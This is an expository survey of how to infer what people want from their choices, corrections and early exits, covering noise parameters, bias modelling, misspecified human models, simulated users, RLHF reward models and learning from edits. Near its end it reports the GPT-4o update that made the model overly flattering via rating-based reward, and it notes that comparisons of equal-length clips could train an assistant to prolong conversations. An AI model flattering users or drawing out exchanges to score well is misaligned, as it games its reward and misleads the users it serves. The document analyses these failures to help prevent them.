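When someone uses an assistant to write a letter, the options they consider depend on what they know about the assistant. A user who quits may have thought that fixing the tone would take four rounds of sentence-by-sentence edits, when one request to rewrite the whole letter would have done it. If the analyst assumes the user considered that request, quitting looks like indifference to the tone. It is safer to assume that people chose among the kinds of request they have made before.

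### People who are still learning

New users don't yet know what the assistant can do and may not know which tone they like, so their early choices reflect this ignorance as well as their preferences.

Giles and Chan found that a learner can sometimes reveal more than an expert. In their simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana. If the buttons are in fact random, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either, so their choices reveal nothing. A learner who presses the left button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they like apples and switch if they don't, so an observer can learn about their preference from whether they switch.

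In a larger simulation on a grid, learners' choices were more informative about their preferences than those of experts, who already knew the grid, when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less informative when choices were more precise (β = 10). The observer had to account for the person's learning. When it treated a learner as an expert, the probability it gave to the true preference function stayed close to its initial 4%. An observer that modelled learning but had one detail of the learning rule wrong usually did much better. Giles and Chan conclude that letting people practise before collecting data is sensible.

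*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that acts while the person is still learning. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, and the robot chooses that option or a different one. The person then sees how good the result is, but the robot does not.

If the person already knows what they like and suggests it most often, the assistant can choose their most frequent suggestion. If the person is still learning what they like, this rule can fail permanently. Suppose someone tries a formal letter first, finds it acceptable and asks for another. An assistant that treats this as a settled preference will keep writing formal letters, and the person may never find out that they prefer warm ones. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when the person always suggests whatever has worked best so far. They also prove that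 the assistant can avoid it if the person suggests the best option so far more often than any other. To do this, the assistant must make sure that the person keeps trying every option, but less and less often.

People who learn badly on their own can be easy to help. One simulated person repeated an option after a success and switched at random after a failure. This strategy is poor on its own, but it lets a robot helper infer how each round went. Over 50 rounds with four options, the person and robot together averaged 3.5 fewer successes than they would have had by always choosing the best option. This was almost as good as the best unaided strategy, which averaged 3.2 fewer.

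Chan and colleagues got these results in a very simple world where nothing carries over from one round to the next, using simulated people who follow rules the researchers chose. They trained the robot by trial and error on each rule, so the work shows that modeling a person's learning can help, but not how to infer the way a real user learns.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can guarantee without controlling the person's experience. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, copying the person's latest choice does almost as well as the person. But the observer can't tell how much better one option is than another, which matters to an assistant deciding whether a better tone is worth another round.

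The observer can infer the person's preferences from how often they choose each option, provided that the person follows the noisy-rational model and their estimates of the options' values approach the truth. If the person learns fast enough, the bound on the average error falls roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices cut the bound to about a tenth. The bound gets worse the less often the person chooses their least-chosen option, so the method suits people who keep trying all the options. The observer must also know β, which sets how reliably the person chooses the option they think is best.

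### How much noise to assume

People may choose carefully between two openings but decide carelessly whether to continue. A single β for both would give too much weight to the decisions about continuing and too little to the choices between openings.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* estimates β separately for each kind of feedback. The experimenters give people a known goal, watch how well they pursue it, and choose the β that makes their behaviour most probable. For letters, an experimenter could pay people a fixed sum for a finished letter of a given kind and record when they continue.

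Assuming too much noise is a smaller mistake than assuming too little. For example, the person from the start values a warmer tone at either 6 or 1, faces one round at cost 2, and stops once.

| Assumed β | Probability that the tone is worth 6 after one stop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.04% |

If the true β is 0.5, an observer who assumes 0.1 learns too little from the stop. An observer who assumes 2 becomes almost certain that the person doesn't care, even though people who do care stop 12% of the time. The same experiments include a proof that, whatever β the observer assumes, the true preference function fits the choices of a person who never makes mistakes as well as any other function.

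In a study of seven people, fitting β improved what the observer learned from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the system also chose which kind of feedback to request, because it could ask for comparisons when demonstrations were unreliable. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

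In simulations, fitting β also helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they were optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. A person who overestimates how many rounds remain is pessimistic in this sense, so fitting β can't replace modelling people's expectations.

### Specifying biases or learning them

The analyst must either assume or learn how people's expectations go wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time, while one who blames a preference for immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

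An analyst who specifies the bias correctly needs little data and can solve the planning problem exactly. But nobody has a full list of human biases, and specifying the wrong one can lead to conclusions like the second observer's. Learning the bias avoids the need for a list, but it still requires some assumptions because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a preference.

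Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the analyst already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. They use a neural network whose structure imitates planning. When some preferences are known, they first train the network to reproduce the person's choices in those tasks. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the unknown preferences in the other tasks until it predicts the choices there. When no preferences are known, they learn the network and the preferences together and keep the network close to optimal planning.

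With simulated people on a grid, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve with better networks, so the result is weak evidence about what a current system could do. It also came from small navigation tasks in which nobody had to decide whether to give up.

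They recommend a middle ground between the two approaches, and early quitting suits one. The analyst can specify the stopping equation, which has a clear rationale and few parameters, and learn only how expectations change after a good or bad draft. Tasks with a known payment would help, because G is then fixed and the analyst can infer from a drop in the rate of continuing after a failure how many extra rounds people now expect. The analyst would have to check the assumption that the same people revise their expectations in the same way when they write their own letters.

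## Testing the model of the person

A fitted model that predicts people's corrections and exits may still be wrong about what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system can work well with the wrong preference function if it only has to imitate people. But an assistant needs the right preference function to decide how much work a letter deserves.

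### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about the plan and misses two days, it gets only 98 right. An analyst who chooses the more accurate model would then infer the wrong preferences. The error becomes clear when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person takes it and the chosen model predicts another day of the boring task.

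The correct model may not predict a person's behaviour best, even on finer details such as which boring tasks they pick. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect it to, but they point out that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models that included grammatical structure.

The problem is worse when records are short, and most services have only brief records of many people. If 35% of sessions end after the first draft and the log doesn't identify users, everyone may be abandoning about a third of their letters, or about a third of people may be abandoning all of theirs. The goal may also lie outside the log. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student whose online reading leaves a record but whose exam and later internship do not. Someone who copies a stiff draft into their email and rewrites it there looks the same in the log as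 someone who was satisfied with it.

One suggestion is to focus on testing the predictions most closely tied to preferences. For a person who quits early, these include how they respond when the remaining effort suddenly changes.

### How errors in the human model affect the inferred preferences

No human model is exactly right, so an analyst needs to know how much a small error in the model affects the inferred preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) compared the error in the model with the error in the inferred preferences. They measured model error by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's probabilities match the person's real behaviour and grows as the two diverge. They measured preference error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the preference function.

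In the worst case, a model that is almost right about a person's behaviour can still lead the observer to get their preferences badly wrong. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half of the largest possible.

In a rough version of the construction, a person sets the warmth of a letter on a dial from 0 to 1, and the observer sees one choice, at exactly 1. The observer infers a strong taste for warmth. In fact the person likes cold letters but greatly overvalues a tiny interval of the dial next to 1. Because the person rarely lands in that interval, the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly, but it fails at the one point the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because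 the person's quirk has to occur exactly where the data were collected.

They also prove a reassuring result under two conditions. One preference function must fit the data best, and both the person's behaviour and the model must be strongly log-concave. This means that, as a preference parameter varies, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount m. Then, on average over possible datasets,

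squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/m) × KL divergence

A better human model therefore lowers the limit on the error, but the limit can be very loose when the choice is whether to quit. Suppose person A values the letter at 10 and expects six rounds, while the observer assumes five. With c = 2 and β = 0.5, the observer infers a value of 8, an error of 2. If the letter could be worth anything from 0 to 20, the formula only guarantees an error below about 19. The limit is this loose because people who almost always quit or almost always stay behave much the same whatever the letter's exact value, which makes m tiny.

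The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which going up is best when a reward is low or high, but not in between. Early exits can have the same pattern. Suppose a person values a perfect letter at G. With the assistant, they can get a letter worth 80% of G for 4 units of effort, or they can write a perfect one alone for 6. People with G below 5 give up, those with G between 5 and 10 stay, and those with G above 10 leave to write the letter themselves, so the people who value the letter least and those who value it most both leave early.

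In the experiments, better models of the person gave better inferences. One set simulated people on a grid who could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, riskier path to a goal worth 3. Short-sighted people settled for the waypoint more often. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the error in the model, but less than proportionally.

Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people who steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad in a computer game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed too early. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players. As they moved the observer's assumptions step by step from near-perfect play to this imitation, its estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. These results are encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and no player had to decide whether more effort was worthwhile.

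### What later work adds

In the later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If one person values warmth at 0.01 and another at −0.01, the numbers are close but the preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is 0 only when two preference functions rank every way of acting in the same order, and they reach more pessimistic conclusions than Hong and colleagues.

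They prove that an error in the discount factor γ, however small, can lead to a preference function almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of an error about how actions change the situation. In the letter example, this includes an error about how likely a round is to succeed.

A wrong assumption about γ can reverse a recommendation when a large effort and a large gain nearly cancel. Suppose a grant application takes 90 units of effort now and is worth 92 at the next step. To a person with γ = 0.9, going on is worth −90 + 0.9 × 92 = −7.2. An observer who knows the effort but assumes γ = 0.95 concludes that the application is worth about 87. An adviser who uses γ = 0.99 should recommend finishing the application if it is worth 92, but dropping it if it is worth 87. With an effort of 2 and a letter worth 10, the same mistake about γ gives 9.5 instead of 10, and the recommendation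 stays the same.

Errors in β do less harm. If only β is wrong, all the inferred values are too large or too small by the same factor, so their order stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong noise level as a rescaling. But the error only rescales the values if all of them are free to change. For example, if an analyst fixes c = 2 and n = 6 for person A and assumes β = 0.1 instead of 0.5, they will infer that the letter is worth 2 rather than 10.

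The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues found small errors in particular tasks with one unknown, while Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee for every possible preference function. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some preference functions in advance may avoid the worst cases, as long as the true one remains. For letters, an analyst could reasonably assume that each round takes about the same modest effort. That assumption helps with γ, but a wrong assumption about the number of rounds still directly changes the inferred value.

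### A sequence of tests

The following tests start with the one that takes the least work. An analyst should fix any failure before going on, because later results are hard to interpret if the estimation is unsound.

| Test | Result that counts against the model |
|---|---|
| Recover known preferences from simulated people | The estimates miss the true values, or are precise when the data leave them open |
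| Refit under rival rules of patience | Rules that fit about equally well rank the preferences differently |
| Change the expected effort but not the outcome | The inferred worth of the outcome changes |
| Change how many rounds away the outcome is | People stay or leave at rates that contradict the assumed foresight |
| Predict quits in a new task | A plain exit rate predicts them at least as well |
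| Ask people who left why they left | Their reasons differ from the ones the model assigns |

In a simulated recovery test, the analyst chooses G, c, n and β, simulates some letters, and checks whether the method finds the chosen values. If all the simulated people expect six rounds, the exits determine only β(G − cn), so a sound method should give a wide range for G. If it gives a narrow range around 10 instead, that answer came from the analyst's starting assumptions. The analyst should then simulate people who break the model's rules, for example by quitting when a fixed budget runs out, and check how much the estimates change.

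**Rival rules.** *Human irrationality* shows why this comparison matters with a simulation of a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward can't be much worse than the large one. For letters, the analyst can fit a fixed budget, recomputed patience and a limited planning depth, and check whether tone ranks above length under each. If the rankings differ, they depend on the choice of rule, but the difference doesn't show which rule is wrong.

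The analyst can also fit early and late letters separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier methods for modeling imperfect people usually assume that the way a person acts stays fixed. If G seems to rise with experience, the person may simply be learning what the assistant can do.

**Expected effort.** The discouraged people from the opening example, with β = 0.5, and indifferent people with β = 1 both quit 73% of the time. Suppose the analyst takes 50 people who quit at this rate and truthfully tells them that one round will finish the letter. The model of discouragement predicts that 44 will continue, and the model of indifference predicts 13.

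As before, people must believe the message, and it must not change how good they expect the letter to be. Some people also correct a draft to teach the assistant, so everyone should know that the assistant won't learn from the session.

A test of how far ahead someone plans should keep the total effort constant, because making a task longer usually adds effort too. For example, the job application worth 10 that needs three rounds at 2 units each can be split into four rounds at 1.5 units. Without discounting, someone who considers the whole task starts it 88% of the time in both versions. Someone who plans only three rounds ahead starts the three-round version 88% of the time but the four-round version only about 10% of the time, because their plan no longer reaches the finished application. For someone who considers the whole task with γ = 0.9, the rate falls only from 72% to 67%.

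The analyst can test the model on a new task by fitting it to letters, then predicting exits from job applications without refitting. Paying a fixed sum for a finished application makes its value known, so a wrong prediction must come from how the model treats effort, patience or noise. The model should also be compared with a plain exit rate, because good prediction may not require modelling preferences. In Kim and colleagues' study of foresight, direct imitation predicted people's actions better than any model with a preference function. The analyst should score exits after failed rounds separately, because a model can predict the overall exit rate correctly but be wrong about who leaves.

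Asking people why they left can test the model. Suppose it attributes 60 of 100 exits to discouragement, but only 20 people say the work would have taken too long. Unless unequal response rates explain the gap, the model is probably wrong. People's explanations can be wrong too, but they provide evidence that choices alone can't. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, so even his choices under changed conditions could mislead an observer about his values.

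One idea is that choices made after careful thought are a better guide to someone's values, but nobody has yet turned this into a practical and reliable method. A modest version for letters would be to ask people a day later whether they would have wanted a better draft if it had taken no further effort.

### Simulated people as test instruments

Simulated people are useful because the analyst knows exactly what they want. In an early attempt to make them less perfect, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for systems that learn from comparisons. A simulated teacher looks at two short clips of a robot and responds as follows:

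1. If both clips are poor, the teacher skips the question.
2. If the clips are about equally good, the teacher rates them equal.
3. Otherwise, the teacher chooses between them, either perfectly or with the noisy-rational formula.
4. The teacher may then give the opposite answer by mistake, with a probability of 10% in the benchmark.

Lee and colleagues tested a perfect teacher and five others, each of which differed in one way. One was noisy, one made mistakes, one skipped pairs of poor options, one rated similar options as equal, and one was short-sighted. The learning methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did badly when the teacher was noisy or made mistakes. In a difficult walking task, a teacher who skipped poor pairs or rated similar options as equal was more useful than one who always chose between the two options.

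However, the short-sighted teacher doesn't look ahead to future effort. It gives more weight to the end of a clip, so with a discount of 0.9, the first step of a 20-step clip counts only 14% as much as the last. The number of questions is fixed in advance, and no teacher gets discouraged and quits. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a method copes with missing answers, although it can test whether the method copes with bad ones.

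Language models can play more lifelike users. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, June 2026) compares these simulated users with real customers. The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. In 793 of them, the parent eventually paid.

Chen took 374 of these conversations and stopped each one at up to three points. At each point, a language model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale:

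resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3), deciding (4)

The bias is the simulated score minus the real score, averaged over each conversation. If the real parent says "busy" (0) and the simulated parent asks "How much?" (3), the difference at that point is 3.

| | Average bias | Resisting, real → simulated | Considering, real → simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who later paid | +0.09 | 16.0% → 13.6% | 33.7% → 46.6% |
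| Parents who never paid | +0.40 | 25.1% → 13.5% | 21.9% → 40.1% |

The simulated non-buyers resisted about half as often as the real ones and considered buying nearly twice as often, but were no more likely to reach the deciding stage. The gap between the two biases was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.46. Chen found similar gaps when a different model played the parent and when a different model rated the messages. The simulated buyers also considered the purchase more often than real buyers did.

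Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested reduced the overall bias from 0.24 to −0.04, so the simulated parents looked realistic on average. But the gap between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, at 0.29. The simulated parents became more resistant in both groups, so the simulator underestimated the interest of real buyers.

This is good evidence that ordinary prompting doesn't reproduce which customers lose interest, but it comes from one author and one service, and language models did all the rating. Each comparison needs a real message, so the study measures resistance shortly before people leave, not whether a simulated customer would stop replying. It also doesn't show why the parents lost interest. They may have cared little, disliked the price or expected a long process.

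### What success in simulation can establish

A method that works with simulated people will work with real people if they behave similarly. In the 2026 clarification studies, simulated users left after a randomly chosen number of questions or when a budget ran out, so the results can't show how an assistant would affect people who leave because they expect many more questions.

Simulated users who rarely leave can also make a slow method look better than it is. Suppose an assistant delivers a useful letter only after four rounds. If 88% of simulated users stay through each round but only 73% of real users do, 60% of the simulated users get the letter, compared with 28% of the real ones. The simulated success rate would be more than twice the real one, even if the simulated users' preferences exactly matched those of real users.

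Chen also found that the simulator was most misleading after the sales agent applied pressure. After a pitch, 75% of simulated parents considered the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Comparing two assistants on simulated users could therefore favour the pushier one.

Analysts should use simulated people to find faults in an estimation method and see how it fails under different quitting rules. To claim that the method works for real users, they need data on real users quitting. They should also compare simulated and real behaviour separately for people who stay and people who leave, since an average across both groups can hide errors that matter for each.

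### When rival models fit equally well

Sometimes two models pass the same tests. Person A continues 27% of the time, which fits both a model where the letter is worth 2 and A expects two rounds, and a model where it is worth 10 and A expects six. The analyst should report both values and the assumption behind each, because averaging them to 6 would hide the disagreement and give a value that neither model supports.

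*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to predicting AI systems. Several accounts of how an agent understands the world can fit its past behaviour, so the paper works out the set of actions the agent might take in new conditions.

The analyst can then look for an observation for which the models' predictions differ. If A learns that one round remains, the models predict that A will continue 50% and 98% of the time. If A learns that three rounds remain, they predict 12% and 88%. Telling A that three rounds remain, if that is true, is therefore the better test. If the two models were equally likely at first and A continues, the probability that the letter is worth 10 rises to 88%.

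Watching a person for longer may never settle the question. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. Suppose an assistant's drafts are good 40% of the time, but the person using it mistakes half of the bad ones for good. This person sees success 70% of the time and acts exactly like an accurate judge whose assistant succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices has to guess which of the two it is.

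Biechy and colleagues show that a series of deliberate failures can reveal whether people increasingly dismiss an option's bad results once they trust it. People with this bias will stay with the option, while unbiased people will switch. The test can fail for people whose misperception doesn't depend on what they already believe. Deliberately giving people bad drafts also wastes their effort and may drive them away, so it is better to start with a truthful message about the remaining work.

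Until it has such evidence, the assistant should act only where the models agree. Under both, A would like a warmer letter, so the assistant should write one if doing so has no downside for A. If the change would cause a delay that A values at −3, it is worthwhile only if the warmer letter is worth 10, so the assistant should ask first.

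## Using the method to train AI systems on human feedback

Developers usually train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than inferring separately what each user wants. They collect judgements from many people, train a model to predict those judgements, and then train the assistant to write replies that the model scores highly. RLHF relies on the noisy-rational formula, so it has the same difficulty inferring what people want when they look ahead or give up.

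### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater sees two replies to the same request, A and B, and picks one. A neural network called a reward model gives each reply a score, r, and the developer assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy-rational formula for two options with β = 1. Fixing β does no harm here because the scale of the scores can adjust to match how consistent the raters are.

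Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is −ln P(the reply the rater chose). Suppose the model scores a warm letter at 1 and a formal one at 0.5, which gives a 62% probability that a rater chooses the warm letter. The loss is 0.47 if the rater chooses the warm letter and 0.97 if the rater chooses the formal one. If 73% of raters choose the warm letter, training widens the gap between the scores to about 1. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write letters with high scores.

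The formula leaves out the rater's own effort. Suppose raters who read both letters to the end pick the better one 90% of the time, and those who skim pick it 60% of the time. If half of them skim, the better letter wins 75% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap between the letters is 1.1 instead of 2.2. This does little harm if raters skim all letters equally, but if they skim mainly long ones, the reward model will give too little weight to quality in long letters.

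Feedback from ordinary users also comes only from people who haven't quit, so it needs the correction for selection described earlier.

### What a rater judges in an unfinished exchange

Raters often see only a clip of a longer task, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement or one round of a conversation. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what they judge:

- **Reward within the clip**, or partial return, adds up the gains and costs that the clip shows.
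- **Regret** measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best available from where it starts.
- **Bootstrapped return** is the reward within the clip plus the reward that the rater expects afterwards.

For example, suppose a finished letter is worth 10 and each round takes 2 units of effort. In clip A, the letter needs one more round, but the assistant wastes a round on a pointless question. In clip B, the letter needs three more rounds, and the assistant completes one of them.

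| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Best value available at the start | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Reward within the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Expected reward afterwards | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 + 8 = 6 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| Regret | 8 − 6 = 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who judge only the reward within the clip choose A half the time. Those who judge bootstrapped return choose A 88% of the time because the letter in A is nearly finished. Those who judge regret choose A 12% of the time because the assistant in B made no mistakes.

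Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) write in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that most work on RLHF assumes raters judge only the reward within each clip. They give an example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. The other escapes with a scrape. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so the usual assumption implies that raters prefer the car that is about to crash.

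To test the assumption, the researchers taught online workers a game in which a delivery van gains 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses a small amount with each move. Each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, versus 0.62 for reward within the clip and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement over reward is modest, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to a worker's actual choice from about 54% to 57%. Still, the workers did look beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in reward within the clip, they tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

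Knox and colleagues then learned preference functions from training sets of different sizes. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to it.

These results are stronger evidence that raters consider the future than that they judge clips by regret in particular. Moves in this game had predictable results, so regret and bootstrapped return differed only in whether they accounted for the clip's starting point.

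### Why clips of equal length can hide the cost of effort

If raters judge only the reward within the clip, and all clips have the same length, their choices can't reveal how much effort a round takes. Suppose two clips each last three rounds, and only one ends with a finished letter worth 10. The difference between their scores is

(10 − 3c) − (0 − 3c) = 10

for any cost c. Knox and colleagues show how serious this can be. In a task where each step costs 1, the best plan is to finish quickly. If the learned preference function instead gives a gain of 1 for each step, the best plan is never to finish, yet both functions predict the same choices between clips of equal length.

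An assistant trained on such comparisons could therefore learn to prolong conversations. The developer can reduce this risk by including complete exchanges of different lengths, so that c no longer cancels.

### Separating what raters want from what they expect

Regret also has a weakness. An observer who uses it to infer preferences has to assume that the rater understands the task. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that an assistant will ask ten more questions after the first, and so prefers a clip in which it starts writing immediately. An observer who assumes that the rater knows how many questions will follow may conclude that the rater dislikes even a single question.

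*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses bootstrapped return to avoid this mistake. It fits two functions to the choices: r, for how much the rater values what happens in the clip, and V, for what the rater expects afterwards. The fear of ten more questions then affects V but not r. The paper proves that if raters choose this way, r reflects their goals even when their expectations are wrong.

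The theorem assumes that raters imagine the future that would follow each clip and choose the clip whose future they prefer. It also assumes that they expect a clip to affect later events only temporarily. This second assumption may not hold if one clip would drive a user away for good and another would not.

In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the other side. The method recovered the same preference function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because V then cancels. For letters, a developer could show raters two exchanges that end with the same draft, so that their choice depends on what happened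 along the way.

Bootstrapped return is the most robust of the three models. It also recovers the right preferences when raters judge only the reward within the clip, since V can then be 0. But if raters judge regret and have false beliefs about the task, none of the three models reliably recovers what they want. Marklund and Van Roy tested only simulated raters, so it is still unclear which case best matches real raters.

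### Training raters to fit the model

A developer can try to change how raters judge instead of changing the model to fit them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a similar delivery game. They taught participants the value of each outcome, then tried to get them to judge clips by either the reward within the clip or regret.

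| Method | People per group | Effect when aiming for reward within the clip | Effect when aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure beside each clip | 39–43 | Choices fitted better | Choices fitted better |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Choices fitted better | Choices fitted better |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Choices fitted better | No clear change |
| Change only the question | 9 | Choices fitted slightly better | No significant change |

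The figures beside the clips came from the true preference function, which developers don't have in practice, but they can realistically train people or change the question. Participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" when the aim was for them to judge by reward within the clip, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" when the aim was for them to judge by regret. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a different question was meant to make people consider expected outcomes, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret. Developers should therefore test a question's wording before relying on it.

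A closer fit did not always produce a better preference function. When people had learned to judge reward within the clip and stayed in the same game, the functions learned from their choices performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model, which cannot identify some preferences even when people's choices follow it.

The researchers suspect that training in regret failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people out. Participants in that group reported being less able to concentrate than those who learned the simpler rule. They also had less room to improve, since people's choices already fitted regret fairly well without training. Raters may judge regret well by intuition but find it exhausting to calculate. Because the researchers replaced participants who failed checks of attention and understanding, the final data may also understate how many people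 the training tired out.

Most feedback for language models concerns a single reply, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this largely removes the differences between the accounts. The score for a reply can include whatever the rater expects to follow. However, the rater may not have to make the effort the user does. Someone paid to compare replies can approve of a clarifying question without having to answer it, or reject one that would have saved the user three rounds of conversation.

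### Learning from edits

Assistants also receive feedback from ordinary use. An edit is especially informative because it shows what the person wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe a writing assistant that learns from edits without retraining its language model:

1. It finds earlier documents similar to the current one and combines the preferences it inferred from them into a short description, such as "bullet points, brief".
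2. It adds the description to its instructions and writes a draft.
3. The user edits the draft. The cost is the smallest number of word fragments that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to the edited version.
4. If the cost is above a small threshold, a language model infers a preference that would explain the edits. Otherwise, the assistant keeps the description it used.

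In tests on summaries and emails, with 200 rounds each, this method required less total editing than the alternatives. Users can also read and correct the description, which they can't easily do with a reward model.

GPT-4 played the user in these tests, with instructions about what to prefer. It checked whether each draft met the preference and edited those that did not. It never decided that a draft was too much work to fix.

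A real person might abandon a draft that needs too many edits. Suppose the person makes the 10 small changes one draft needs, but abandons another that needs 200 and writes that letter alone. The method would record 10 edits for the first draft and 0 for the second, which makes the worse draft look better. The assistant would also keep the description of the person's preferences that it used for the abandoned draft, and reuse it for similar letters. Shivaswamy and Joachims' algorithm avoids this error because it learns nothing from an unedited draft. A developer using Gao and colleagues' method could record whether the person sent or copied the draft, and count an unedited draft as a success only if they did.

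### Ratings, regenerated answers and departures

Other signals are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

| Signal | Common interpretation | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a new answer | The first answer was poor | The person was curious, and trying again took one click |
| A positive rating | The answer was useful | The answer was flattering |
| A long session | The assistant was valuable | The task took too many rounds, or the person found it hard to stop |
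| Leaving | The task was done, or it failed | The person was satisfied, indifferent or discouraged |

Someone who asks for a new answer must think it has a reasonable chance of being better. A person who leaves may be just as unhappy with the first answer but trust the assistant less. A developer who counts only new requests as complaints will therefore record the fewest complaints from the people who trust the assistant least.

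Automatically scoring every departure as a success can reward the wrong assistant. Suppose two assistants draft letters, and everyone who gets the right tone leaves satisfied. The other users would value a fix at 6, with c = 2 and β = 0.5. Assistant X gets the tone right first time in 60% of letters, and the other users expect one more round, so 12% of them quit. Assistant Y gets it right first time in 40%, and the other users expect four more rounds, so 73% of them quit. In total, about 65% of X's users and 84% of Y's leave after the first draft, so Y scores higher even though it gets the tone right less often.

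| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leave satisfied | 60% | 40% |
| Leave discouraged | 5% | 44% |
| All who leave after the first draft | 65% | 84% |
| Share of leavers who are satisfied | 93% | 48% |

If the developer scores every departure as a success, Y scores higher than X. Scoring every departure as a failure puts X ahead, but an assistant that always got the tone right would then get a failing score every time. The developer should instead use each person's expectations and earlier choices to estimate how likely it is that they left because they were satisfied, and check the estimates by asking a random sample of people why they left.

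In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company explained the following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company's standard evaluations and small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

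We cannot tell from the account how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. But it is consistent with the problem of short-sighted feedback. People can enjoy praise for a business plan immediately, while the harm from following a bad plan comes long after they have rated the response.

Session length has a similar problem. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider a platform that aims to benefit its users but sees only how much they use it. In their model, people have impulsive preferences, which can keep them moving to the next item, and longer-term preferences about how to spend their time. Longer use may therefore mean that the content is better or that users find it harder to stop.

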